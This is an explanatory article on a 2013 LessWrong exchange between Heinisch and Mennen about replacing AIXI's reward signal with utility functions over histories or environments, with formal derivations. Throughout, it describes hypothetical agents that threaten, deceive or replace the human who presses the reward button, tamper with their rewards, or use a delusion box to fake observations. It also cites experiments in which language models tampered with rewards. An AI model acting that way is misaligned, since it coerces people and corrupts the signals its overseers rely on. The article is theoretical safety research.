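# "Save the Princess: A Tale of AIXI and Utility Functions": Giving AIXI Preferences over Environments

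## AIXI and the case against a reward signal

"Save the princess: A tale of AIXI and utility functions" is a theoretical post that Anja Heinisch published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 February 2013. It is about giving AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, its own preferences over the future instead of a reward that somebody sends it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. AIXI starts out ignorant of its world, learns from what it observes, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. No real computer could run it, but its definition is short and exact, which makes it useful for studying what a very capable machine would do with a given goal.

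The exchange behind the post began with Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions*, which GreaterWrong (2012), a mirror of the forum, dates to 14 November 2012. Heinisch, who had just become a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a Californian research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events. Alex Mennen replied on 17 December with another design, in which utility depends on the program that runs the world as well as on the agent's behaviour. The February post compares the two designs, which both respond to the same complaint about rewards.

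### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $y_k$ and the environment returns an observation $x_k$, which includes a numerical reward $r(x_k)$. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents AIXI as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. The model is ambitious in that it assumes little about where the agent's observations come from.

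AIXI assumes only that some computer program produces its observations. Any program $q$ that takes in actions and outputs observations is a hypothesis about the world, and AIXI considers all of them at once. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI therefore starts by giving simple worlds far more credence than complicated ones. The weights add up to at most one because no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program.

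Learning is elimination. AIXI feeds its past actions to every program and discards each one whose output differs from what it actually saw. The survivors keep their relative weights. Together they give a probability for any future observations, given the actions the agent might take:

$$M(x_{k:m}\mid yx_{<k},\,y_{k:m})=\frac{\sum_{q:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q:\,q(y_{<k})=x_{<k}}2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

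The denominator sums the weights of all programs that fit the history before cycle $k$. The numerator sums the weights of those that also produce the future $x_k,\dots,x_m$. $M$ is the universal mixture, which represents all of AIXI's beliefs.

Heinisch's February post uses a more general form, in which an environment $\nu$ may return probabilities instead of definite observations, so that $M=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu$, where the weight $w_\nu$ shrinks as $\nu$ gets more complex. The programs behind some of these environments can stall, and then the probabilities of all possible next observations total less than one. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the theory has to allow semimeasures because no algorithm can tell which programs yield proper probabilities and filter out the rest.

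With beliefs in place, the choice of action is a matter of looking ahead to the last cycle $m$:

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\bigl(r(x_k)+\dots+r(x_m)\bigr)\,M(x_{k:m}\mid yx_{<k},\,y_{k:m})$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest expected total of all remaining rewards, assuming that it will see each observation before choosing its next action and will choose that action in the same way. The formula takes maxima over what the agent controls and uses sums to average over what it does not control, weighting the possibilities by $M$. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent alternates between acting and observing.

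AIXI would require infinite computing power and an oracle that can determine whether any given program halts. It also assumes dualism, meaning that the agent's own computation takes place outside the world it reasons about.

### Bob's button

Heinisch's case against rewards starts with an agent that gets a reward whenever a human called Bob pushes a button. The arrangement comes from reinforcement learning, where a person watches an algorithm and rewards the outputs they approve of. Heinisch argues that a sufficiently smart AIXI will work out that furthering Bob's goals is only one way to get the button pushed. It can also threaten Bob, deceive him, or get someone more compliant to take his place. Having a box compute the reward and show it on a screen instead does not help much, because the agent may be able to reprogram the box.

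The formula bears this out. It contains $r(x)$ and has no term for Bob. Suppose one cycle is left, the agent can either serve Bob or threaten him, and just three programs have survived the history:

| What the program computes | Length | Share of belief | Press after service | Press after threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob rewards service and resists threats | 10 bits | 1/2 | yes | no |
| Bob ignores service and gives in to threats | 11 bits | 1/4 | no | yes |
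| Bob presses either way | 11 bits | 1/4 | yes | yes |

Service has an expected reward of 3/4 and a threat has 1/2, so AIXI serves. If there is another cycle and the first act of service goes unrewarded, that observation rules out both programs in which service earns a press. The only program left is the one in which Bob gives in to threats, so AIXI threatens him. Bob's wishes mattered only as far as they helped AIXI predict the button. In the words of the February post, the reward framework "only ensures that the button gets pressed". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raises the same worry about practical machine learning, that a human in the reward loop gives the agent an incentive to coerce or harm that human.

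A commenter under the February post objected that the example of a man with a button does not generalise, because the reward mechanism may be beyond the agent's reach. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can only observe a chess board and move pieces on it, so no amount of computing power would let it blackmail its programmers. The commenter added that tampering may be possible without being likely, since it is worthwhile only when easier than doing the job.

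Deep Blue is an awkward example here because it scored positions with an evaluation function that its programmers had built in, which is closer to Heinisch's remedy than to the reward scheme being criticized. But the points about what an agent can reach and what is easiest for it are sound. In the table, AIXI begins by serving Bob because that has the higher expected reward.

Whether seizing the button is the better bet depends on how much time is left. Suppose honest service earns a press in three cycles out of four, while seizing the button takes 50 cycles without any reward and then brings a press in every cycle. With 100 cycles left, service is worth 75 presses and seizure 50. With 1,000 left, service is worth 750 and seizure 950. The two are equal at 200 cycles, and beyond that seizure is worth more. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, because the loss from seizing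 the button happens once and the gain recurs for as long as the agent runs.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter (AIXI's inventor) and Osborne examine when an agent would try to control its reward signal. They start from an ambiguity in what a reward means. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this, because somebody sent every reward it received. Programs of this kind therefore never drop out of AIXI's mixture. But if the agent even once gets the button pushed while Bob is plainly unhappy, and still receives the reward, it loses every program with the intended reading, in which reward depends on Bob's happiness.

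The argument that this ambiguity leads to actual interference rests on six assumptions. Cohen defends them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, which concerns agents that plan over the long term in an unknown environment. One assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about that environment at least as well as a human does. Another, as summarized in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, concerns the range of actions open to the agent, and it fails for a system that can do only a few restricted things. A third is that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent at a game if winning is possible. Here, the opponent is whoever guards the reward.

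Given these conditions, the commenter's position and the paper's differ less than it first seems. A chess machine fails the condition on actions, and it forms no hypotheses about where its score comes from. AIXI meets the condition on hypotheses by definition, since it weighs every computable one. Whether it can affect Bob depends on what its output channel connects to, which the formula doesn't specify. Heinisch's claim that a smart agent will "most likely" find its way to threats therefore needs an extra premise about what the agent can affect. The claim is stronger for agents with a wider range of actions and a longer horizon. Cohen is highly confident but not certain. Using deliberately optimistic figures, Cohen estimates a 10 percent chance that every dangerous agent run by incautious developers would break at least one assumption, though this estimate isn't based on measurement.

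The same essay also addresses the objection that a trained agent might never pursue reward. Cohen grants that a program trying to win at chess could accumulate reward without aiming at it. An agent repeatedly placed in unfamiliar video games could not, because it has to work out what produces reward in each one. The objection does not apply to AIXI, whose formula maximises reward.

The commenter wanted evidence that such exploits are likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues only that they are possible, since humans can see how they would raise the reward and there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models tampered with their rewards under constructed conditions, along with work showing that reward hacking increases as an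 imperfect measure is optimised harder. Because the conditions were constructed, the experiments are little guide to how often tampering happens in ordinary use, but they show that it does not require anything like AIXI's infinite resources.

### Utility in place of reward

Heinisch's first remedy keeps AIXI's beliefs and planning method but changes what the agent maximises. The agent would have preferences over how the future goes and judge for itself how good a given history is.

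To put preferences into a formula, the February post uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among outcomes and gambles on outcomes. The theorem has four conditions. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity), and some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity). Its preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option (independence). An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some real-valued function. Heinisch takes the conditions to be widely accepted requirements of rationality and assumes from there on that the agent has such a function.

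Call it $U$. It takes a whole history and returns a number, and it goes where the sum of rewards used to be:

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\max_{y_{k+1}}\sum_{x_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}U(yx_{1:m})\,M(x_{k:m}\mid yx_{<k},\,y_{k:m})$$

This is standard utility, which applies the same function to a history whichever environment produced it. Rewards are a special case: if the reward remains an ordinary part of what the agent sees and $U(yx_{1:m})=r(x_1)+\dots+r(x_m)$, the agent acts as the original AIXI does. The sum now includes rewards already received, but these are the same whatever the agent does next, so they don't affect its decisions. Other choices of $U$ can depend on the agent's actions, the order of events, or any pattern in the observations, and don't have to depend on Bob's button.

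Some of AIXI's mathematics carries over easily. Unlike rewards, which have to be bounded because they belong to a finite set of possible observations, $U$ can be unbounded. Its expected value is still finite as long as the agent looks a fixed number of cycles ahead, because there are then only finitely many histories to average over. When asked whether AIXI remains Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, Heinisch was "quite sure" that it does but had not written down a proof.

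The drawback is that somebody has to supply $U$. Heinisch concedes that saying "we can just define" a utility function skips the really hard question of how to recognise and describe the patterns in the universe that people value. She concludes that specifying a utility function is strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the function has to be known ahead of time, and strictly safer for the same reasons.

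Writing a utility function does seem harder than giving rewards, because Bob can approve of things he could never have described in advance, and he can change his mind while the agent is running. The claim that a utility function is safer holds in a narrower sense. The reward sum is itself one possible $U$, so the best $U$ must be at least as good as rewards. But the $U$ that a fallible designer actually writes may be worse, and a mistake in it stays there after the agent is switched on. Having a utility function also doesn't restrain an agent by itself, so any safety has to come from what the function says. For any behaviour, we can define a $U$ that gives 1 to the histories in which every action matches that behaviour and 0 to all others, and an agent that maximises this $U$ will behave in exactly that way.

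Even a carefully written standard utility function $U$ depends only on the history, so it must give two worlds the same score if they show the agent the same things in response to the same actions, even if what the agent sees in one of them is fake. When Heinisch first proposed $U$, a commenter asked how a machine could tell real utility from apparent utility using sensory data alone. Mennen raised the same problem a month later. $U$ can penalise actions that look like tampering, since actions are part of the history, but the penalties would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw in them.

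## Utility functions defined on environments

A standard utility function cannot represent preferences about anything the agent will never observe. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, accepted a similar limit by defining utility on sequences of perceptions, but called this perhaps the paper's most philosophically questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. Mennen's design drops the assumption by letting utility depend on the program that runs the world.

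### Mennen's derivation

A program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including events the agent never observes. Mennen therefore wanted a utility function $U(q,y_{1:m})$ that takes a program and a sequence of actions. But $q$ does not appear in AIXI's formula, which instead uses $M$, a sum over all programs that no longer distinguishes between them.

Mennen's solution is to write the total out again. The denominator of $M$ is positive and the same for every option, so dropping it doesn't change which action comes out best. What remains is the reward total multiplied by a sum over programs. The rewards are the same for every program in that sum, so they can move inside it:

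$$\sum_{q:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}\bigl(r(x_k)+\dots+r(x_m)\bigr)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each term now belongs to a single program, and a number that depends on the program can take the place of the rewards:

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}U(q,y_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Suppose the agent has seen only a closed door, and two programs fit this history. A lamp behind the door is off in one program and on in the other. A standard utility function must assign the history a single number, but Mennen's $U$ can assign 0 to the first program and 1 to the second. Mennen concluded that an agent with this kind of utility function would have no reason to tamper with its senses.

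The drawback is that somebody has to define $U$ for every program. A program is a string of bits, and a lamp could be encoded anywhere in its workings, in any format. $U$ has to detect the lamp in every such encoding.

### The equivalence lemma

Heinisch's February post restates the proposal for environments $\nu$ that return probabilities. Each environment gets its own utility function $U_\nu$. Write $h$ for a complete history $yx_{1:m}$ and $\nu(h)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to its observations when the agent takes its actions. Where the standard agent's formula has $U(h)\,M(h)$, Heinisch puts

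$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,U_\nu(h).$$

Heinisch's first lemma is that this environment-specific form and standard utility are equally expressive, meaning that every agent of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind that makes the same choices. The easy direction starts with a standard $U$ and sets $U_\nu=U$ for every $\nu$. The common factor $U(h)$ then comes out of the sum, leaving $U(h)\,M(h)$.

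For the other direction, take any family $U_\nu$ and define

$$U(h)=\frac{\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,U_\nu(h)}{M(h)}.$$

Multiplying by $M(h)$ gives back the sum, so the two agents assign the same number to every complete history. They plan over these numbers in the same way, so they choose the same actions. The division is always defined because each finite history is produced by at least one program, so $M(h)$ is never zero.

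By Bayes' theorem, $w_\nu\,\nu(h)/M(h)$ is the credence the agent would have in $\nu$ after the history $h$. So $U(h)$ is the average of the environment-specific utilities, weighted by these credences.

Mennen and Heinisch had settled this weighting in the comments under Mennen's post. Heinisch first proposed adding up $U(q,y_{1:m})$ over all programs that fit. Mennen objected that the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ were missing. Without them, a million-bit program would influence the result as much as a ten-bit one. Heinisch answered that $M$ already contains the weights, so they would count twice. Adding them to the sum with no other change would indeed multiply every history's value by an extra factor of $M$. Mennen's corrected version, which Heinisch accepted, puts the weights inside the sum and divides by the mixture.

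In the lamp example, let the environment with the dark lamp have weight 3/4 and the one with the lit lamp 1/4. Both predict the closed door with certainty, so

$$U(h)=\frac{\tfrac34\cdot 0+\tfrac14\cdot 1}{\tfrac34+\tfrac14}=\frac14.$$

If the weights are swapped, $U(h)$ is 3/4. In both cases, $U(h)$ is the probability that the lamp is on, so the translation depends on the prior.

This matters when a designer reuses a utility function in an agent with a different prior. Suppose the agent has an alternative to staying at the door, with utility 0.4 in both environments. Under the first prior, staying is worth 1/4, so the agent takes the alternative. Under the second, staying is worth 3/4, so it stays. If the designer copied the value 1/4 from the first agent into the second, the second agent would leave, against the preferences that both were meant to share. The functions $U_\nu$ can be copied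 safely because they contain only the preferences.

The lemma also needs the sum over environments to converge. Even with a fixed last cycle, the sum can diverge if the utility function on environments is unbounded, because infinitely many programs fit any finite history. Unbounded standard utility functions don't cause this problem when the last cycle is fixed. If $U$ assigned every program $q$ a utility of $2^{\ell(q)}$, each term in Mennen's sum would equal 1 and the total would be infinite. Mennen prevents this by assuming that $U$ is bounded.

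### The cost of dividing by M

Although each form can imitate the other, Heinisch tentatively prefers the environment-specific form because of what an algorithm can approximate. A function is enumerable if an algorithm can approach its value through estimates that only rise, and approximable if the estimates may also fall.

$M$ is enumerable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate it for sequences of observations by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total when that program finishes printing the sequence. The total approaches $M$ from below, but no algorithm can compute in general how far below $M$ it still is.

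If an algorithm can enumerate the utilities $U_\nu$ and none of them is negative, the sum in Heinisch's formula is enumerable too. The quotient after dividing by $M$ may not be, because it falls when the estimate of $M$ rises. Suppose an algorithm working on the lamp example finds the program with the lit lamp first. Its estimates of the numerator and of $M$ are both 1/4, so its estimate of $U$ is 1. When it finds the other program, its estimate of $M$ rises to 1 and its estimate of $U$ falls to 1/4. If it had found the programs in the opposite order, its estimate of $U$ would have risen from 0 to 1/4.

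Leike and Hutter prove that the conditional probabilities of $M$, which are quotients with $M$ in the denominator, are approximable but not enumerable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) starts from the same results, since AIXI's beliefs are a version of $M$ for environments that respond to actions.

Heinisch gives no proof for the utility function itself, but a simple case provides one. Let $U_\nu$ be 1 for a single environment, which produces each observation by a fair coin toss, and 0 for all others. After $n$ observations, the translated utility is $w\,2^{-n}/M(h)$, where $w$ is the coin environment's weight. Better estimates of $M$ lower the estimate of this utility. If another algorithm could approach the utility from below, the two algorithms together could compute it, and therefore $M$, to any accuracy. But $M$ is not computable, so no such algorithm exists.

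However, the claim doesn't hold for every family. When all the $U_\nu$ are the same enumerable function, $M$ cancels and the result is enumerable. The loss also affects only $U$ itself, while the agent's choices depend on $U(h)\,M(h)$, which equals the enumerable sum that the translation started from. Heinisch's argument is therefore a good reason to write preferences in the environment-specific form, but that form doesn't make the agent's decisions any easier to approximate.

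### Programs and semimeasures

Mennen liked the February post but was not sure about replacing programs with semimeasures. A program determines its own internal state at every step, so an agent can care whether a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) is printing zeros on tape that the agent can't see. A semimeasure may be just a table of probabilities for observations. Mennen had wanted to avoid privileging observations over unobserved events, and would accept semimeasures only if the correct one, together with the observations, determined everything that happens. A deterministic program with a noisy observation channel would qualify. Heinisch thought the two versions of AIXI were pretty much equivalent and asked for an example where they differ.

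Two programs might differ only in whether a lamp behind a closed door is lit. If some action would open the door, the programs predict different observations after that action, so they define different semimeasures and can have different utility functions. If no action can ever open the door, they predict the same observations whatever the agent does. They then define the same semimeasure $\nu$, so $U_\nu$ cannot distinguish a lit lamp from a dark one.

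The averaging from the lemma shows why Heinisch is still right about behaviour. Let $w_\nu$ be the total weight of all programs that compute $\nu$, and let $U_\nu$ be the weighted average of Mennen's utility over those programs. An agent that uses these weights and utilities acts exactly as Mennen's does, even if one of its actions switches the hidden lamp. But the average again mixes preferences with beliefs, and it is hard to construct because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same environment.

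### Unlimited futures

An agent with no last cycle needs another way to calculate expected utility. At cycle $k$, Hutter's AIXI looks ahead to a much later cycle $m_k$. Mennen objected that $U$ should receive everything that determines what happens, and this method would leave out the actions after $m_k$. The method is also dynamically inconsistent, because the agent looks further ahead at the next cycle and may abandon the plan it has just begun.

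Discounting is the usual alternative. Heinisch calls a utility function episodic if it is a sum of contributions from individual cycles, like AIXI's total reward. Over an endless future, such a sum can grow without limit. Discounting multiplies the contribution of cycle $k$ by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which keeps the total finite as long as the contributions are bounded.

Heinisch grants that discounting suits human intuition, since people might die at any moment, but dislikes it because it "doesn't respect the given utility function" and can make the agent miss out on infinite utility. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, an endless run of perfect cycles that starts at cycle 1,001 counts for less than half a percent of one perfect cycle at the beginning.

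Mennen agreed that discounting is inelegant but thought some unequal treatment of time steps was unavoidable. Getting a reward of 1 on every even step is presumably better than getting it on every third step. Yet both sequences contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the steps turns one into the other. A utility function that ignores the order of steps has to value the two sequences equally.

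De Blanc proved that if an agent considers every computable environment and has a computable, unbounded, real-valued utility function, the expected utility of any policy over an endless future is infinite or undefined. Short programs can describe enormous numbers, so the utilities of some environments grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and the expected utility contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. Heinisch had hoped to avoid this problem by using a larger number system, such as the Levi-Civita field, which contains infinite and infinitely small numbers that a computer can approximate.

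Mennen keeps $U$ bounded and does not discount. The agent compares policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions in response to observations:

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\;\sup_{p}\sum_{q:\,q(y_{<k})=x_{<k}}U\bigl(q,\,y^{pq}_{1:\infty}\bigr)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the policies that agree with the agent's past actions and choose $y_k$ next, and $y^{pq}_{1:\infty}$ is the infinite sequence of actions that results when $p$ interacts with $q$. The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. It replaces the maximum because there may be no best policy among infinitely many.

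Mennen shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent can choose $a$ or $b$ at each step. Choosing $a$ forever is worth 0, and choosing $b$ for the first time at step $n$ is worth $1-1/n$. At step 10, choosing $b$ would yield 0.9, but the agent chooses $a$ because it could then get arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing $b$ later. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never chooses $b$ and ends up with 0.

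A continuity condition fixes this problem. If a series of action sequences agrees with a given sequence for more and more steps, their utilities must approach that sequence's utility. The example violates this condition because sequences whose first $b$ comes later and later have utilities approaching 1, while the sequence they approach, $a$ forever, has utility 0. Mennen proves that if $U$ is bounded and continuous for every program, some policy attains the supremum and the agent follows such a policy. The proof builds a series of policies that approach the agent's policy and whose expected utilities approach the supremum. Continuity makes their utilities converge within each program, and boundedness ensures that the many improbable programs contribute little to the total.

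For utility functions that are not continuous, Mennen suggests fixing a tiny $\varepsilon$ at the start, picking any policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, and following it forever. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent in the example would commit to choosing $b$ at some step after the hundredth.

Continuity has some of the same effect as discounting. Within any one program, the agent's actions after some point must be able to change the utility only by a tiny amount. This excludes some natural preferences, such as giving a history utility 1 if the agent never causes a certain disaster and 0 if it does. A disaster at step one billion would then matter as much as one at step 1, which violates the condition. Heinisch's complaint that discounting changes what the designer asked for therefore applies to continuity too, though less severely.

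Mennen's variation in the comments shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary. Suppose choosing $a$ forever is worth 1, and a new action $c$ makes the utility −1,000 if it comes before the first $b$. This function is not continuous, yet an agent that fully trusts itself chooses $a$ forever and gets 1. An agent that might choose $c$ by accident should choose $b$ at some point. If the chance of an accident is one in a million per step, it should do so at step 32, where waiting one more step would gain about 0.00095 but carry an expected loss of about 0.00100.

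Heinisch also doubted that an algorithm could handle a utility function over infinite sequences, since there are uncountably many such sequences. Mennen replied that the function could take an endless stream of actions as input and use only finitely many of them for any desired precision, which Mennen considered equivalent to continuity. De Blanc similarly defines a computable utility function using upper and lower bounds that converge as the algorithm reads more of the sequence. Continuity alone is weaker, because it guarantees that a finite beginning of the sequence is enough but not that any algorithm can compute the bounds.

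### A general theory of utility for AIXI

In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter made continuity the basis of a general utility-based AIXI. They cite Mennen among earlier proposals and believe they are the first to rigorously formulate a general class of utility functions for such agents. Their function $u$ takes a finite or infinite history and returns a nonnegative number. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected $u$.

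Wyeth and Hutter warn of a case almost identical to Mennen's, in which an agent receives $1-1/t$ for first choosing a certain action at time $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, so no optimal policy exists. An optimal policy does exist if $u$ is continuous, because the space of infinite histories is compact. Any infinite sequence of these histories has a subsequence that converges to some history, so the agent can't keep improving without approaching an outcome that is itself available.

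Some histories are finite because some programs stall. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 brings a reward of 1, and action 2 brings a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the reward at time $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing 1 is worth 1. Under this interpretation, the zero point of the reward scale matters, because if every reward is negative, dying is the best outcome. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents.

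They also propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent evaluates its policy under the worst possible way of assigning that probability. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* describes the missing probability as "the worst possible thing happening" instead of the history literally ending. When utility is total reward, the two interpretations give the same value if zero is a possible reward and no reward is negative.

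The pessimistic interpretation has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if $u$ is enumerable and never negative, and the environment is enumerable, then the value of the best policy is enumerable. With negative rewards and the death interpretation, that value can fail to be enumerable.

*AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's introduction to the work, describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs, and one step needs correcting. The theorem assumes that enumerability implies continuity, but the $1-1/t$ function is a counterexample. An algorithm can enumerate it by estimating 0 until the agent takes the relevant action, then raising the estimate to $1-1/t$. Yet the function is discontinuous and has no optimal policy. The theorem therefore needs continuity as a separate assumption to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The computability result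 still holds for the supremum, which an algorithm can approach from below by examining more and more policies.

Wyeth and Hutter write that their work subsumes the earlier proposals. However, Mennen's functions take programs rather than histories, so they fit the theory only if averaging turns them into suitable functions of histories. The paper does not check this, and the averaged function can be discontinuous. For example, let a program be worth 1 if it would ever show a flash of light to an agent that always chose $a$, and 0 otherwise. This value doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so it trivially satisfies Mennen's condition.

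Suppose instead that the agent always chooses $a$. Every program that fits a history with its first flash at step $n$ has utility 1, so the average is 1, however large $n$ is. Every program that fits the history without any flash has utility 0, so the average is 0. As the first flash comes later, the histories get closer to the one without a flash, but their utility stays at 1 rather than approaching 0. Mennen's condition restricts how utility changes when the actions change within one program, while Wyeth and Hutter's also restricts how it changes when the observations change.

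The averaged functions can also fail to be enumerable, because of the division by $M$. Mennen's agent doesn't need them to be enumerable or continuous in the observations. Mennen's own theorem guarantees an optimal policy without continuity. With a fixed last cycle, the value of the best policy is enumerable whenever Mennen's $U$ is enumerable and nonnegative, because an algorithm can approximate the sum over programs from below without dividing by $M$.

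## The delusion box and the rescued princess

Mennen's main claim for the new design was that it would stop the agent from wireheading, which means raising the measure of success directly instead of achieving what it was meant to measure. The word comes from experiments published in 1954, in which rats neglected to eat to keep sending current through a wire into their brains' pleasure centres. AIXI can't rewire itself, because its computation happens outside the world in the theory, but it can tamper with what it sees. Heinisch's February post examines a device for doing so.

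### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a delusion box, a hypothetical mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. Each action consists of a program $d$ for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first, $d$ leaves the observations unchanged. The agent doesn't know about the box in advance but can discover it by exploring.

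Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise and how they weight the future. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward. Let $P$ be its probability that the world contains a box. If it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle, it can expect an average reward of at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect some lower reward $r$ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one. Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

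$$P>P\,r+(1-P),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r=0.5$ the threshold is 2/3, and for $r=0.9$ it is about 0.91. The agent may use the box at a lower probability, since the calculation favors honest work by assuming that it earns the full reward wherever there is no box. If honest work earned 0.5 there too, the box would be better at any probability above 1/2. Either way the threshold is below 1, and Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent sure enough that the box exists.

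The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the real goal takes ten actions to reach, but a string of seven observations would satisfy the utility function. Faking the string is worth at least $P\cdot2^{-7}$ and reaching the real goal at most $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the delusion box once $P$ exceeds 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something trivially predictable, so it never has to learn how the inner environment works.

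The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the worlds that still fit the history $h$. The delusion box doesn't help the agent rule out any world that contains a box, because the agent wrote the box's program and knows it would show the same thing in every such world. Observing the inner environment can rule out many of these worlds, so the agent observes it directly.

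Ring and Orseau offer these as informal arguments, not full proofs. For the knowledge-seeker, they argue only that an ideal version, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box "consistently", and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But it avoids the box because its goal is to gain information, so a designer with any other goal still needs another utility function.

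### Saving the princess

Heinisch thinks the other three utility functions make it easy for the programmer to overestimate the likelihood of some scenarios and forget others. The post's title comes from an example in which designers assign high utility to histories that seem to lead to the rescue of a damsel in distress. They don't foresee that the agent is much more likely to save a princess by playing *Super Mario*, a video game in which the hero rescues one.

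Suppose the agent has one choice left, between playing the game and going on a quest. If it plays the game, it always sees a rescued princess, but the rescue is real only in worlds with a total weight of 0.1, perhaps because the console there controls a real rescue robot. If it goes on a quest, it has a 0.3 probability in every world of rescuing the princess and seeing her rescued.

| Choice | Expected utility if sights count | Expected utility if rescues count |
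|---|---|---|
| Play the game | 1 | 0.1 |
| Go on the quest | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that gets utility 1 for seeing a rescued princess plays the game instead of going on the quest. With environment-specific utility, the designers can assign 1 to the same sight in worlds where the rescue is real and 0 in worlds where it is not, so the agent goes on the quest.

A standard utility function could produce the same choice by assigning 1 to seeing the princess after a quest and 0.1 to seeing her after a game. But 0.1 is the agent's credence that the game rescues anyone, so this function mixes beliefs with preferences, as in the lamp example. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions have the same drawback because they also score histories.

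### The lemma and its assumptions

Heinisch's second lemma is that AIXI never chooses to build a delusion box if its utility function is well specified. By the equivalence lemma, we need only consider environment-specific utility functions. Suppose a single action $b$, available only in the last cycle $m$, builds the box in a set $D$ of environments but not in others. Suppose also that the designers have identified every environment in $D$ and set $U_\nu=0$ for every history that ends with $b$ in one of them.

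Apart from a positive factor that is the same for every action, the value of a last action $y_m$ is

$$V(y_m)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_{x_m}\nu(yx_{1:m})\,U_\nu(yx_{1:m}).$$

When $y_m=b$, every term from an environment in $D$ is zero, which leaves

$$V(b)=\sum_{\nu\notin D}w_\nu\sum_{x_m}\nu(yx_{<m}\,b\,x_m)\,U_\nu(yx_{<m}\,b\,x_m).$$

The agent takes $b$ only if $V(b)$ is at least as large as the value of every other action. The observations the box would produce add nothing to $V(b)$, so the agent's only possible reason to take $b$ is the good that $b$ does in worlds where $b$ does not build a box. This completes the proof.

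The proof supports a slightly weaker claim than the lemma. If the game were a real rescue in worlds of total weight 0.4, playing would be worth 0.4 and the quest 0.3. The agent would play, with a 60 percent chance of finding a fake princess. So it can still build a delusion box by mistake, though it never builds one for the sake of the delusion.

The most demanding assumption is that the designers can identify every world with a box. Suppose they overlook fake-rescue worlds with a total weight of 0.25 and score the pictures there as rescues. Playing is then worth 0.35, and the agent plays. The agent would still choose the quest if they overlooked a total weight of up to 0.2, but only because the quest is fairly likely to succeed. If its probability of success were 0.12, overlooking a weight of 0.03 would be enough to make the agent play. If the real world is one of those the designers missed,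 its weight will tend to grow as the agent learns.

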